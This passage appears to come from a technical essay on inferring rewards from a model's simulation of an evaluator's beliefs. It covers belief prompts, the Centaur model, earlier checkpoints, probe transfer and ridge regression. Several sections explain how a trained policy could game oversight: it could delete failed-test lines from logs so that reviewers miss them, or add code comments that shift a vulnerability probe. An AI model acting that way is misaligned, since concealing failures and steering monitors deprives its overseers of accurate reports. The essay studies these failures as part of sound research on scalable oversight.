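Three directions in the model's representation space might record a vulnerability. The first always represents the model's own view. The second represents only the evaluator's belief and is 0 when the prompt mentions no evaluator. The third depends on the role, representing the model's own view by default and the evaluator's belief under a belief prompt.

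| Direction | Flawed program, no prompt | o1 with belief prompt (flaw noticed) | o5 with belief prompt (flaw missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate record of the evaluator's belief | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Role-dependent view | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What Ψ must output | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the role-dependent direction matches the last row, and no weighted sum of the other two does. If Ψ weights the model's own view by *a* and the separate record by *b*, its output is *a* in the first column, *a* + *b* in the second and *a* in the third. To match the last row, *a* would have to be both 1 and 0.

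A learner with only the first two directions would fit every rating but learn the wrong reward. The reviewer rated o5 at 3, which its validity fully explains, so the learner gives the model's own view a weight of 0. It puts the whole penalty of −5 on the separate record, because that is what distinguishes o1 from o5. When the learner applies these weights to trajectories, there is no evaluator in the prompt, so the separate record is 0 and a valid program with a vulnerability gets a return of 3 instead of −2. The policy then has no incentive to avoid vulnerabilities, even though the simulated beliefs contained a perfect record of what the reviewer thought.

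A developer could try to repair this by prompting on both sides. The capable model would process each trajectory after an instruction to think like an evaluator who overlooks nothing. The separate record would then read 1 for every real flaw, and the learned penalty would apply. Lang and Forré's theory doesn't rule this out, but it works only if the model uses the same direction for the ideal evaluator as for the real one. The developer could instead train a probe on each direction and match them by hand, but that requires a list of the evaluator's features, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

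By contrast, a record of the truth that persists next to a role-dependent direction does not violate the condition, because Ψ can ignore it. The role-dependent direction doesn't even have to change completely. Suppose the reading along it falls only to 0.4 for o5 and every other flaw the reviewer misses. Ψ can then subtract 0.4 times the model's own view from the role-dependent reading and divide by 0.6. This gives 1 for a flawed program without a prompt, 1 for o1 and 0 for o5, as required. If the size of the change varies from flaw to flaw, this correction leaves errors, which the division magnifies. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that it would vary, since the same model's representations changed a lot after some texts and hardly at all after others.

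### Centaur, a model trained to imitate people

Centaur is the largest attempt to fine-tune a language model to imitate people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and its training dataset, Psych-101, which covers 160 psychological experiments and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text and fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict the choices. Training counted only errors on the participants' responses, so the model did not learn to reproduce the instructions.

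The fine-tuning left Llama's original weights unchanged and added a small trainable correction to each layer. If X is the input to one of the layer's matrices W, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

The constant α sets the size of the correction. L₁ reduces the input to 8 numbers and L₂ expands these to the size of the output, so each correction can change the output along at most 8 directions. Together, the corrections have 0.15% as many weights as the original model. This limited change gives some reason to hope that most of Llama's concepts stay where they were in its representations, as a shared Ψ requires, but doesn't guarantee it, because the corrections build up from layer to layer.

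Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than Llama did in every experiment, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models (geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report). Fine-tuning also improved predictions for experiments with a new cover story, an additional option or an entirely new subject (logical reasoning).

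In a set of economic games, participants had to predict the choices of either another person or an artificial agent. Centaur reached 64% accuracy for people but only 35% for the artificial agent, a pattern similar to that in the original human study. Fine-tuning can therefore reproduce at least some of the difficulties people have.

Centaur also appears to lack other human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the most basic constraints on human thought do not apply to the model, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. An evaluator's blind spots often come from such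 constraints. A reviewer may miss a flaw because they have forgotten a line read five minutes earlier, and a model without this memory limit has to learn that kind of mistake from examples.

#### Whether Centaur uses the content of the task

Some critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu raised this concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it in three ways on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. The first test removed the instructions, the second replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, and the third left only the sequence of choices. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks in the first two tests, and on two of the four in the third. If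 it had followed the misleading instruction, its predictions would have been very inaccurate.

The same shortcut would undermine a simulated evaluator. If a reviewer approves nine programs out of ten, a model can predict most verdicts from the earlier ones without using the code. Predicting verdicts this way does not require the model's representation of the code to become more like the reviewer's understanding of it.

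Centaur did predict better with the original text in all these tests, so it made some use of the context. Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this more closely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using fourteen smaller models they had trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each session and the participant's choices, but replaced what the participant saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned, and their performance fell below chance. Past choices alone therefore cannot explain the models' success. This evidence is stronger because the experiment covered about 30 tasks, compared with four in each of the earlier studies. However, it only tested models with at most 14 billion parameters.

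#### Predicting people and acting like them

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between predicting a person's next choice from their previous ones and generating a whole series of choices without using the person's choices. A rule that repeats the last choice can predict well, because people often stick with an option. But if the rule had to generate the whole series, it would choose the same option forever.

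Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur accurately predicted the choices a standard learning model made on this task, but when it made its own choices it adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. It also made many more errors than people do on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of its training and requires inferring a hidden rule that changes without notice.

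The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues plotted how often Centaur chose the better option as the task went on, and found no human-like effect of the number of choices left. Because the teams used different measures, Centaur could match people on one without matching them on the other.

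Independent behaviour is the more relevant test for simulating evaluators, because a belief prompt contains an observation but no record of what the evaluator thought earlier, unless the developer supplies one.

New behaviour is also a problem for fine-tuned models. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on experiments like those in the training data, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. A policy in training will produce behaviour that no evaluator has seen before, and a model fine-tuned to imitate the evaluator may then be no better than the original model. Larger models did better on the new experiments. Oh and Gobet also cite a 2026 study by Binz and others, who found that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, makes models less similar to people. Belief prompts therefore face a trade-off,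 because post-training also makes models follow instructions such as Lang and Forré's.

#### What the match with brain activity shows

Lang and Forré cite an early version of the Centaur paper as evidence that imitation can affect representations as well as answers. In the published version, Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a two-step decision task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression to predict activity from a model's representations and tested it on held-out scans. Centaur's representations predicted activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared.

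In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Here the advantage was only 0.007 in correlation (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant difference. The researchers included this test mainly to check that fine-tuning had done no damage, so the small effect is unsurprising.

The result on the decision task shows that training on choices alone can make representations more informative about people's brain activity, but it does not show that Ψ∘ε̂ = ε. The researchers fitted a new regression for each model, so the result would have been about the same if fine-tuning had moved every concept to a different direction. A reward learner must instead use the same weights on both models. The participants also did not overlook any facts that Llama represented, so the scans cannot show whether the model stopped representing facts that the person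 had missed.

Some psychologists doubt that predicting choices reveals much about thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary that Pirolli co-wrote, argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Oh and Gobet partly agree, describing such models as estimates of how predictable people are, not theories of how they think. The objection matters less for reward learning than for psychology, because a belief model doesn't need to reproduce the steps of human thought as long as its representation encodes the evaluator's belief in the right direction.

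### Testing the condition directly

Lang and Forré suggest checking this with a sparse autoencoder. A developer would train it on the unadapted capable model, apply it to the prompted model, and see whether the interpretable features match what the evaluator believes. For the code reviewer, the latent for vulnerabilities should activate for o1 but not for o5.

Such a test requires knowing what the reviewer actually believes, which a developer could learn by asking reviewers what they noticed in programs with known flaws. It also requires a comparison with a neutral prompt, because any long text before a program might weaken the latent. The prompted model would then seem to share the reviewer's oversights when it had only become worse at detecting flaws.

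An inactive latent would still be hard to interpret. The prompted model might have stopped representing the flaw, or might represent it in a way the autoencoder doesn't recognise. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually assume an autoencoder's features keep the same meaning throughout a text, and their results cast doubt on this assumption. Latents were also unreliable in the probing studies, so an ordinary linear probe would be a better tool. The developer would train one probe for vulnerabilities on the capable model and apply it unchanged to the prompted model, where its output should match the reviewer's judgements. A second probe, trained on the prompted model to detect the real flaws, would show whether the model still represents information the reviewer lacked. If it does, the reward learner might pick up that information, which is the problem of leakage.

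Lampinen and colleagues already used much of this design when they trained a probe without a conversation and applied it during role-play. However, they tested truth in general rather than a specific flaw, and the roles were not evaluators with known beliefs. Repeating their experiment with code reviewers would require only a set of programs, a record of what the reviewers noticed and access to a model's activations.

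Adaptation may succeed only in some cases. A prompt may reproduce the reviewer's beliefs about syntax errors but not about vulnerabilities, or work for short programs but not long ones. Lang and Forré suggest that the learner could then use only the ratings for which the simulated beliefs match the reviewer's. These would include the easy cases that the reviewer judges correctly and any mistakes that the adapted model reproduces.

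## Limiting what the model sees or knows

A belief prompt instructs the capable model to disregard information the evaluator lacks, but the model still has access to that information. Lang and Forré also suggest two ways to keep it out. A developer can show the model only what the evaluator saw, or replace the model with a version from earlier in its training.

### Giving the model the evaluator's view

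The first option needs no adaptation. The developer runs the capable model on the observation alone:

ε̂(o) = λ̂(o)

This is meant for what Lang and Forré call pure partial observability, where the evaluator is limited only by what they can see, so a more skilled observer would learn nothing more from the same observation.

Suppose an agent builds a program, runs its tests and deploys it. The evaluator values a deployed program at 3 and a failed test at −5, and reads three logs. In log A, the tests pass. In log B, a test fails and the failure appears in the log. In log C, a test also fails, but the agent has removed the line with the test results. The evaluator knows that logs are sometimes incomplete and puts the chance of a failed test in C at 20%. The evaluator therefore rates A at 3, B at 3 − 5 = −2, and C at 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.

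Under pure partial observability, the model also reads a failure of strength 0.2 in log C. The learner then fits all three ratings with weights of 3 and −5. Applying these weights to the complete record of C, where the failure has its full strength of 1, gives the true return of −2.

In ordinary reward learning, by contrast, the reward model may receive the complete record while the evaluator sees only part of it. B and C contain the same failure, so a reward model with only these two features gives both the average of their ratings, 0, which makes the penalty for a failed test −3. The penalty also depends on how often the agent hides failures. If nine failures in ten go unreported, the average rises to 1.6 and the penalty shrinks to −1.4. A reward model that represents the removal of the line as a third feature can fit every rating by awarding 4 points for the removal, and a policy trained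 on this reward learns to hide its failures.

Giving the reward model only the log during both fitting and use doesn't help either, because it then rewards whatever looks good in the log. The advantage comes from changing the input between the two stages.

| Reward model | Input during fitting | Input during policy training | Value of B (failure reported) | Value of C (failure hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
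| Ordinary, without a feature for the removal | Complete record | Complete record | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, with a feature for the removal | Complete record | Complete record | −2 | 2 |
| Log only | Log | Log | −2 | 2 |
| Matched to the evaluator's view | Log | Complete record | −2 | −2 |

Matching the inputs can leave some ambiguity. The evaluator may object to the removal itself, but none of the three logs shows it, so the ratings provide little evidence of how much the removal matters to the evaluator. To find out, the developer would have to include some logs that show the command that removes the line.

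### When the same view leads to different beliefs

The condition is most plausible when nothing in the observations reveals the missing information, as in the gridworld, where nobody looking from below can tell the rows apart. Even there, the model's estimates of which moves are likely must match the evaluator's. If the model has learned that this agent usually goes straight to the button, it will assign a higher probability to a hit than the evaluator does, although both have the same observations.

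Software tends to leave more traces. Suppose the missing line in log C leaves a gap of 40 seconds between two timestamps, and the tests take that long only when one of them fails and runs again. The evaluator overlooks the gap, but the capable model infers the failure. The simulated belief is then 1 instead of 0.2, so the learner can't distinguish B from C and estimates the penalty at −3, as in ordinary reward learning. A less confident inference causes a smaller error. With a simulated belief of 0.6, least squares gives a penalty of about −4.7 and a value of −1.2 for the hidden failure instead of −2.

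Language models extract more than people do from the same text. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that models often rely on context more heavily than human readers can, which makes their next-word predictions superhuman. This is a reason to expect the condition to fail more often as models improve, unless the observation contains no clues.

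It also fails whenever evaluators misunderstand something they can see. The code reviewer had all of program o5 on the screen, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the passage or the program in front of them. A developer could narrow the observation to what the evaluator actually looked at, for example, by recording which files they opened. This would help if the reviewer never opened the file with the flaw, but not if they read the faulty line and thought it was fine.

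The evaluator may also know more than the model. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people check the output of more capable models. It concludes that the evaluators probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Giving the model the same inputs as the evaluator would leave such knowledge out of the simulated beliefs.

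Changing the length of the input can by itself make a probe perform worse. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested linear probes on a model before and after prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which adapt a model by training additions to its input or layers without changing its original weights. Probes trained before the adaptation scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original representations but only 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding of the same length also made the probes worse. New probes trained on the adapted representations scored 0.74 to 0.80, so most of the information was still there, but the old probes could no longer recover it. The complete record and the evaluator's log usually differ in length too. A developer could check for this problem by removing lines unrelated to the tests and seeing whether the probe's reading for failed tests changes.

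### Using an earlier checkpoint

Even when a capable model is given only the evaluator's observation, it may detect things that the evaluator misses, but a less capable model might miss them too. Lang and Forré's second suggestion is to take ε̂ from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, while still taking λ̂ from the final model. The hope is that the earlier model will miss what the evaluator misses, but store the features it does recognise in the same places as the final model.

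Reading-time studies offer some evidence that a model can be closer to people early in its training. People tend to spend longer on words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the text before it)

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/2 under the model has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. If the model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, surprisal should help predict how long the reader spends on each word.

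Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tracked this relationship during the training of eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers saved many checkpoints. The human data came from 181 people who read short stories one word at a time and from the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. For each checkpoint, Oh and Schuler measured how much its surprisal improved predictions of reading time based on simpler factors, such as word length.

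Most of the models predicted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of their training. At that point, model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, the larger the model, the worse it fitted the reading times. Oh and Schuler suggest that the additional text lets models predict nouns and adjectives that still surprise people. In a second experiment with even smaller models, the smallest fitted worse than somewhat larger ones, so a model can also have too little capacity to form humanlike expectations.

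This gives a developer a reason to look at earlier checkpoints, but not to use the one that predicts reading times best. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue for a simpler explanation of the early peak, which is that reading times depend mainly on how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. The Pythia models' predictions come closest to these statistics after about 2 billion tokens of training. Across three families of models and two sets of eye-tracking data, the more a model's surprisal resembled the statistics for word pairs, the better it tracked the time readers first spent on a word, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99.

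When people read, their eyes usually leave a word in under a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully combined it with the earlier text. An early checkpoint may therefore match reading times because both reflect shallow expectations about the next word. The same checkpoint would be a poor stand-in for a code reviewer, who also has to work out what the program does.

#### What depends on the layer and the measure

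Kuribayashi and colleagues dispute that large models are less humanlike overall. Earlier studies had calculated surprisal from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues also calculated it from the inner layers of 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters, by applying each model's final conversion into word probabilities at every layer. When they used each model's best layer, larger models predicted the human data as well as or better than smaller ones in most cases. In several comparisons of reading times, most inner layers of a large model gave better predictions than the last layer of any model in its family.

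The best layer depended on the measurement. Earlier layers tended to fit eye movements and reading times when people read one word at a time. Later layers tended to fit slower responses, such as the time people needed to choose between two continuations of a sentence, and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Larger models lost their advantage for the continuation task in one dataset and for eye movements in several languages other than English. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) adds that the pattern across layers varies with the reader's proficiency, so a single layer may not suit every evaluator.

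These findings suggest using an inner layer of the final model instead of an earlier checkpoint. The learner would then have to apply weights from one layer to another, and layers can store the same information differently. Kuribayashi and colleagues partly corrected for this with the tuned lens, a trained linear map from each inner layer's representation to the last layer's. A similar map could help a reward learner, but the tuned lens is trained for next-word prediction and may not accurately translate a feature such as "vulnerability".

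Reading times can show that a model expects words that surprise people, but they are weak evidence of whether a reader has noticed a flaw. A reviewer may pause on a line because it contains an unusual name, or read quickly past a vulnerable line and realise the problem minutes later. Kuribayashi and colleagues also averaged the measurements over readers, which hides the differences between evaluators. Eye tracking might be more useful for finding out which lines a reviewer looked at, so that the developer could remove the others from the model's input.

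#### Why a weaker model may have different blind spots

A model may learn to recognise flaws in a different order from people. Suppose a reviewer reliably notices a loop that never ends but overlooks a misspelt library name, which could cause a program to install malicious code. Successive checkpoints of the model might detect neither flaw, then only the misspelling, because the model has learned the names of thousands of libraries but still can't follow a loop, and finally both. No checkpoint would then match the reviewer, who notices only the loop.

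Choosing a checkpoint for its overall accuracy would hide this problem, because a checkpoint, like a prompted model, can match the reviewer's error rate without making the same errors. The developer would have to compare the checkpoint with the reviewer flaw by flaw. Using a different checkpoint for each feature might improve the match, but the developer would then need a list of the evaluator's features and a way to combine representations from several models.

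### Whether features keep their directions

The same Ψ has to work for both models, so even a checkpoint with exactly the reviewer's blind spots would be of little use if it stored the features in different places from the other model.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint represents a vulnerability along a direction of length 1, and further training rotates this direction by an angle θ without changing its length. If the learner's weights point along the old direction and give a penalty of −5 there, the penalty in the final model is −5 × cos θ. That is −4.8 for a rotation of 17°, −4.1 for 35° and 0 for 90°. The new direction may also overlap with another feature's old direction, in which case the penalty would include part of that feature's weight.

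Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured rotations of this kind between four base models, which have only learned to predict text, and two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model fine-tuned on examples curated with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos trained a linear probe to separate unsafe from safe requests in each base model and applied it unchanged to the successors. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on request types held out from the training set, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on requests from other sources.

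AUC measures only ranking, but Tsatsos also reports separation. In the reasoning models, the transferred probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two groups along the successor's own direction. A similar loss would shrink a penalty of −5 to between −4.4 and −4.9, which most reward learners could probably tolerate. However, the probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests in one benchmark that were chosen because they sounded harmful. A direction for code that looks suspicious could survive fine-tuning in the same way, but it would not help with a vulnerability in code that looks ordinary.

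Other results that Tsatsos reviews are mixed. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained directly on the chat version, but this worked poorly for a small Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that base-model features remained relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns. For reward learning, such a change could alter a feature's strength even if its direction stayed the same.

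These studies start from fully trained base models. An early checkpoint has much more left to learn, so its features can move more, and some may not exist yet. Studies that follow features through pretraining generally allow for this. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) both use crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several checkpoints but give each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. The length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* explains that separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would be hard to match, because those trained from different random starting points learn partly different features.

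A crosscoder could help a developer find corresponding directions across checkpoints, but it would not by itself supply the simulated beliefs. The usual design computes one set of latents from all the checkpoints together, so the latents don't show when the final model detects a flaw that the earlier one misses. *Learning to Read Out* adds a step that determines which features are active at each checkpoint, but it studies the matrix that turns representations into token scores rather than the representations themselves.

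A developer could also fit a linear map from the earlier model's representations to the final model's, using inputs that both have processed. If these inputs include flaws that only the final model detects, the map will learn to predict those flaws from anything in the earlier representation that tends to accompany them. For example, if most vulnerable programs in the sample handle text from users, the map may add a vulnerability to the representation of every program that handles such text. It would be safer to fit the map on programs where the two models agree, and then check it on programs where they disagree.

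*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a truth probe on an unmodified model, checks that it works on other datasets, and then applies it unchanged to versions fine-tuned to alter particular beliefs. A reward researcher could similarly apply probes for security flaws across a series of checkpoints. If a probe failed on an early checkpoint, training a new one on that checkpoint would show whether the feature was missing or was represented differently.

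### Removing particular knowledge

A developer can restrict the model's knowledge more precisely if the evaluator's ignorance has a known cause. Suppose a reviewer approved a program in 2023, and researchers discovered in 2024 that one of its libraries was unsafe. A model trained only on text from before the discovery would, like the reviewer, not have read about it. This is a stronger restriction than prompting a current model to ignore everything after 2023. The model could not recall the discovery, though a capable one might still work out from the library's code that it is unsafe.

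Few blind spots can be tied to a particular date, however. The reviewer of o5 may have known that kind of vulnerability well and still missed this one because they were tired or the code was confusing. Changing the training data doesn't reproduce that kind of mistake.

Training a separate model on older text would also bring back the problem of directions, more severely. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Directions that detected the misbehaviour in one model also worked in others with the same base model, but not in those with a different one. Training a single model on text in chronological order and saving a checkpoint at each date would at least keep the two versions related, though their features could still shift.

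Another option is to remove knowledge from the finished model by fine-tuning it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies this with artificial sequences generated by a set of rules. The researchers fine-tune the model on sequences that omit some of the rules. They report that the model's behaviour changes quickly while its representations drift slowly. To test whether the old information is still readable, they train linear probes on sequences that follow the remaining rules and apply them to sequences that use a deleted one.

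If natural language models behave the same way, a model could stop mentioning a flaw long before its representation stops encoding it. The reward learner would still have access to what the evaluator missed. Longer fine-tuning might eventually remove this information, but it would also give the other features more time to move away from the directions that the final model uses. The developer would have to find a point at which the unwanted knowledge was gone and the rest of the translation still worked, and could not tell from the model's answers alone whether such a point existed.

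## Learning the reward and testing it against other methods

Once a developer has simulated the evaluator's beliefs from a prompt, a narrower input or an earlier checkpoint, the rest of Lang and Forré's method looks much like ordinary reward learning.

### The procedure

1. The current policy produces trajectories. The developer stores each complete record ξ and derives from it the observation o that the evaluator will see.
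2. The evaluator gives each observation a rating y.
3. The adapted model processes each observation, and the developer records its representation ε̂(o), a list of d numbers.
4. The learner looks for d weights w that bring ⟨ε̂(o), w⟩ as close as possible to y across all the rated observations.
5. The learner attaches the same weights to the capable model, which gives every trajectory an inferred return Ĝ(ξ) = ⟨λ̂(ξ), w⟩.
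6. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise Ĝ.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is usually also a pretrained network, whose last layer multiplies the representation by a list of weights to produce one number. Those weights are fitted and applied on the same representation, whereas the method here uses different representations in steps 3 and 5.

In this method, the learner should adjust only w to fit the ratings, whereas ordinary RLHF tends to adjust the whole network. If the learner also changed the adapted model's internal weights, it could fit the ratings by moving features to new directions in that model alone, and w would no longer work with the capable model.

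### How many ratings the probe needs

If the learner rules out no list of d weights, and real trajectories vary in all d directions, completeness requires d linearly independent simulated beliefs. A representation with 4,096 entries therefore needs at least 4,096 rated observations, and more if some are nearly identical. OpenAI's 2017 work used about 900 comparisons to train a backflip, and that many would determine the weights along at most 900 of the 4,096 directions.

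With fewer independent observations, infinitely many lists of weights fit the ratings equally well, and regularization decides among them. A common form, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (⟨ε̂(o), w⟩ − y)² + κ · ‖w‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the ratings, and the second penalises large weights. If the constant κ is tiny, the learner finds the smallest weights that fit. These weights assign zero value to any direction perpendicular to all the simulated beliefs.

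This can be a poor guess about the evaluator. Suppose a representation has two entries, a syntax error has the direction (1, 0), and a vulnerability has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The code reviewer's weights for them are −2 and −5. If the reviewer notices only syntax errors, any weight vector whose first entry is −2 fits the ratings, and ridge regression chooses (−2, 0). The learned reward then penalizes a vulnerability by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 instead of 5. The learner inferred this penalty from the angle between two directions in a neural network, without any information about the reviewer's opinion of vulnerabilities. If the vulnerability's direction were (−0.6, 0.8), the same weights would give it a positive reward of 1.2.

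Regularization helps more against small errors in the ratings. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a suspicion of strength 0.01 gave a slightly generous rating, and the learner concluded that a vulnerability was worth +5. If the other weights are known, ridge regression with κ = 0.01 gives +0.05 for the same rating, so the learner is nearly indifferent to the vulnerability instead of strongly favouring it. But the penalty on large weights also weakens correct conclusions. For an accurate rating based on a suspicion of strength 0.1, the same κ halves the inferred weight from the correct −5 to −2.5. For a flaw that the reviewer clearly recognises, the inferred weight is −4.95.

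A developer can also reduce d, for example by keeping only the few hundred directions in which the trajectories' representations vary most. This restricts V̂ and has the usual risk of discarding the direction of a rare vulnerability, which contributes little to the overall variation.

### Comparisons and the missing constant

When evaluators compare observations instead of rating them, step 4 changes. The learner now chooses w to minimise

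−Σ log σ(⟨ε̂(o⁺) − ε̂(o⁻), w⟩)

where o⁺ is the preferred observation in each pair and o⁻ the other one. Only differences between beliefs appear in this formula, so the unknown constant discussed earlier can distort the inferred true returns.

Two features and two trajectories are enough to show how. The trajectories have true features (2, 0) and (0, 1). The evaluator notices only one of the two instances of the first feature, so their beliefs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose they choose the second observation 62% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 means that its perceived return is 0.5 higher. Two candidate lists of weights explain this equally well:

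| Weights | Perceived returns | Inferred true returns | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1 and 1.5 | 2 and 1.5 | The first |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | The second |

A policy trained with the wrong list would follow the worse trajectory, even if the evaluator repeated the comparison a thousand times.

The two lists differ by (1, 1). Adding this to the weights raises each perceived return by the total of the believed strengths, which is 1 for both observations, and each true return by the total of the true strengths, which is 2 for the first trajectory and 1 for the second. Lang and Forré's balancedness condition rules this out by requiring the trajectories to have equal totals as well. If the first trajectory were (1, 0), both lists would rank the second one higher.

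Balancedness holds naturally when the features are counts of steps and every episode has the same length, as in the gridworld, where the strengths always add up to 3. There is no reason to expect a pretrained model's activations to add up to the same total for every input. A more general condition follows from the loss formula. Comparisons determine the value of differences between beliefs, and choosing a policy requires the value of differences between trajectories, so every difference λ̂(ξ) − λ̂(ξ′) should be a weighted sum of differences between simulated beliefs. The example fails this condition because the trajectories differ by (2, −1), which is not a multiple of the difference between the beliefs, (1, −1).

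Adding a constant entry of 1 to every representation, as regression software often does, doesn't help here because the entry cancels in every difference. A third observation does help, such as one in which the evaluator believes neither feature is present. The evaluator would prefer the first observation to this one 73% of the time under the weights (1, 1.5), but would be indifferent under (0, 0.5). In general, d independent differences require at least d + 1 observations, one more than with ratings.

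### Why a good fit to the ratings is not enough

Lang and Forré point out two differences between the data the learner fits and the data on which the reward has to work.

The first is the change from observations to trajectories. The usual machine learning check, on ratings held out from training, can show that ⟨ε̂(o), w⟩ predicts what evaluators will say, but the policy trains on ⟨λ̂(ξ), w⟩, which nobody has rated. The two inputs differ most where the evaluator was mistaken, which is where the method is meant to help. A learner can pass the usual check perfectly and still ignore vulnerabilities, as happened in the example where the model kept a separate record of the evaluator's beliefs.

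If all the assumptions hold exactly, a complete stand-in makes this change harmless, since the right weights are right everywhere. With noisy ratings, the inferred returns of some trajectories are far less certain than others. Let Ê be the matrix with one row per simulated belief, and suppose the ratings have independent errors with standard deviation s. For a least-squares fit, the variance of the error in Ĝ(ξ) is

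s² · λ̂(ξ)ᵀ (ÊᵀÊ)⁻¹ λ̂(ξ)

Suppose that only the weight of vulnerabilities is unknown, and that s = 0.5. From one program whose flaw the reviewer clearly recognises, the learner can infer the value of a full-strength flaw with a standard error of 0.5. From one program in which the reviewer has a suspicion of strength 0.1, the standard error is 5, as large as the penalty. The learner would need a hundred such programs to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

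The formula depends on the ratings only through s, so a developer can use it to decide what to show the evaluator next, or to flag trajectories whose inferred return is very uncertain. It doesn't account for errors in the simulated beliefs or for values that aren't linear in the features.

The second change comes from training the policy. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 result by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to a policy with high regret. A rare error adds little to the average, but optimization favours trajectories whose return is overestimated. Suppose the inferred return is exact for 9,999 of 10,000 equally common trajectories, the best of which is worth 10. The remaining one is worth −5 but has an inferred return of 15. The average error is only 20/10,000 = 0.002, but a policy that maximises the inferred return will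 choose the bad trajectory every time, for a regret of 15.

Ordinary RLHF has the same problem. Developers usually respond by limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point and by collecting new judgements on what it has learned to do. In this method, new ratings will correct the reward only if the adapted model also makes the evaluator's mistakes on the new behaviour. Suppose the policy learns to write programs with a kind of vulnerability that the reviewer misses but the adapted model detects. The reviewer rates these programs highly even though the simulated beliefs include the flaw, so the learner reduces its penalty for the flaw, and each further round of ratings makes the reward worse.

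The policy may also learn to influence the representation. Lampinen and colleagues reversed the readings of factuality probes by placing text before a question, and a language-model agent writes much of the text in its own trajectory. If some code comments lower the vulnerability reading, training will favour programs that contain them. Removing comments before computing λ̂(ξ) would block this route, but the policy could still use variable names and log messages.

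### What other methods assume about the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and Forré compare their proposal with other approaches by asking what each one assumes about ε̂. Ordinary feedback learning uses a single representation, which amounts to setting

ε̂(o) = λ̂(ξ)

It treats the evaluator as someone who believed everything the capable model represents. Three other approaches keep this equation and try to limit the damage when it is false. They have different consequences for a flaw that reviewers usually miss:

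| Approach | How it deals with false beliefs | Value of a flaw that reviewers usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback learning | Ignores them | Penalty too small, or absent |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Hopes that a capable model won't learn the evaluator's errors | Correct only if the errors are hard to learn |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Uses only cases that the evaluator judges correctly | Correct if the flaw also occurs in easy cases |
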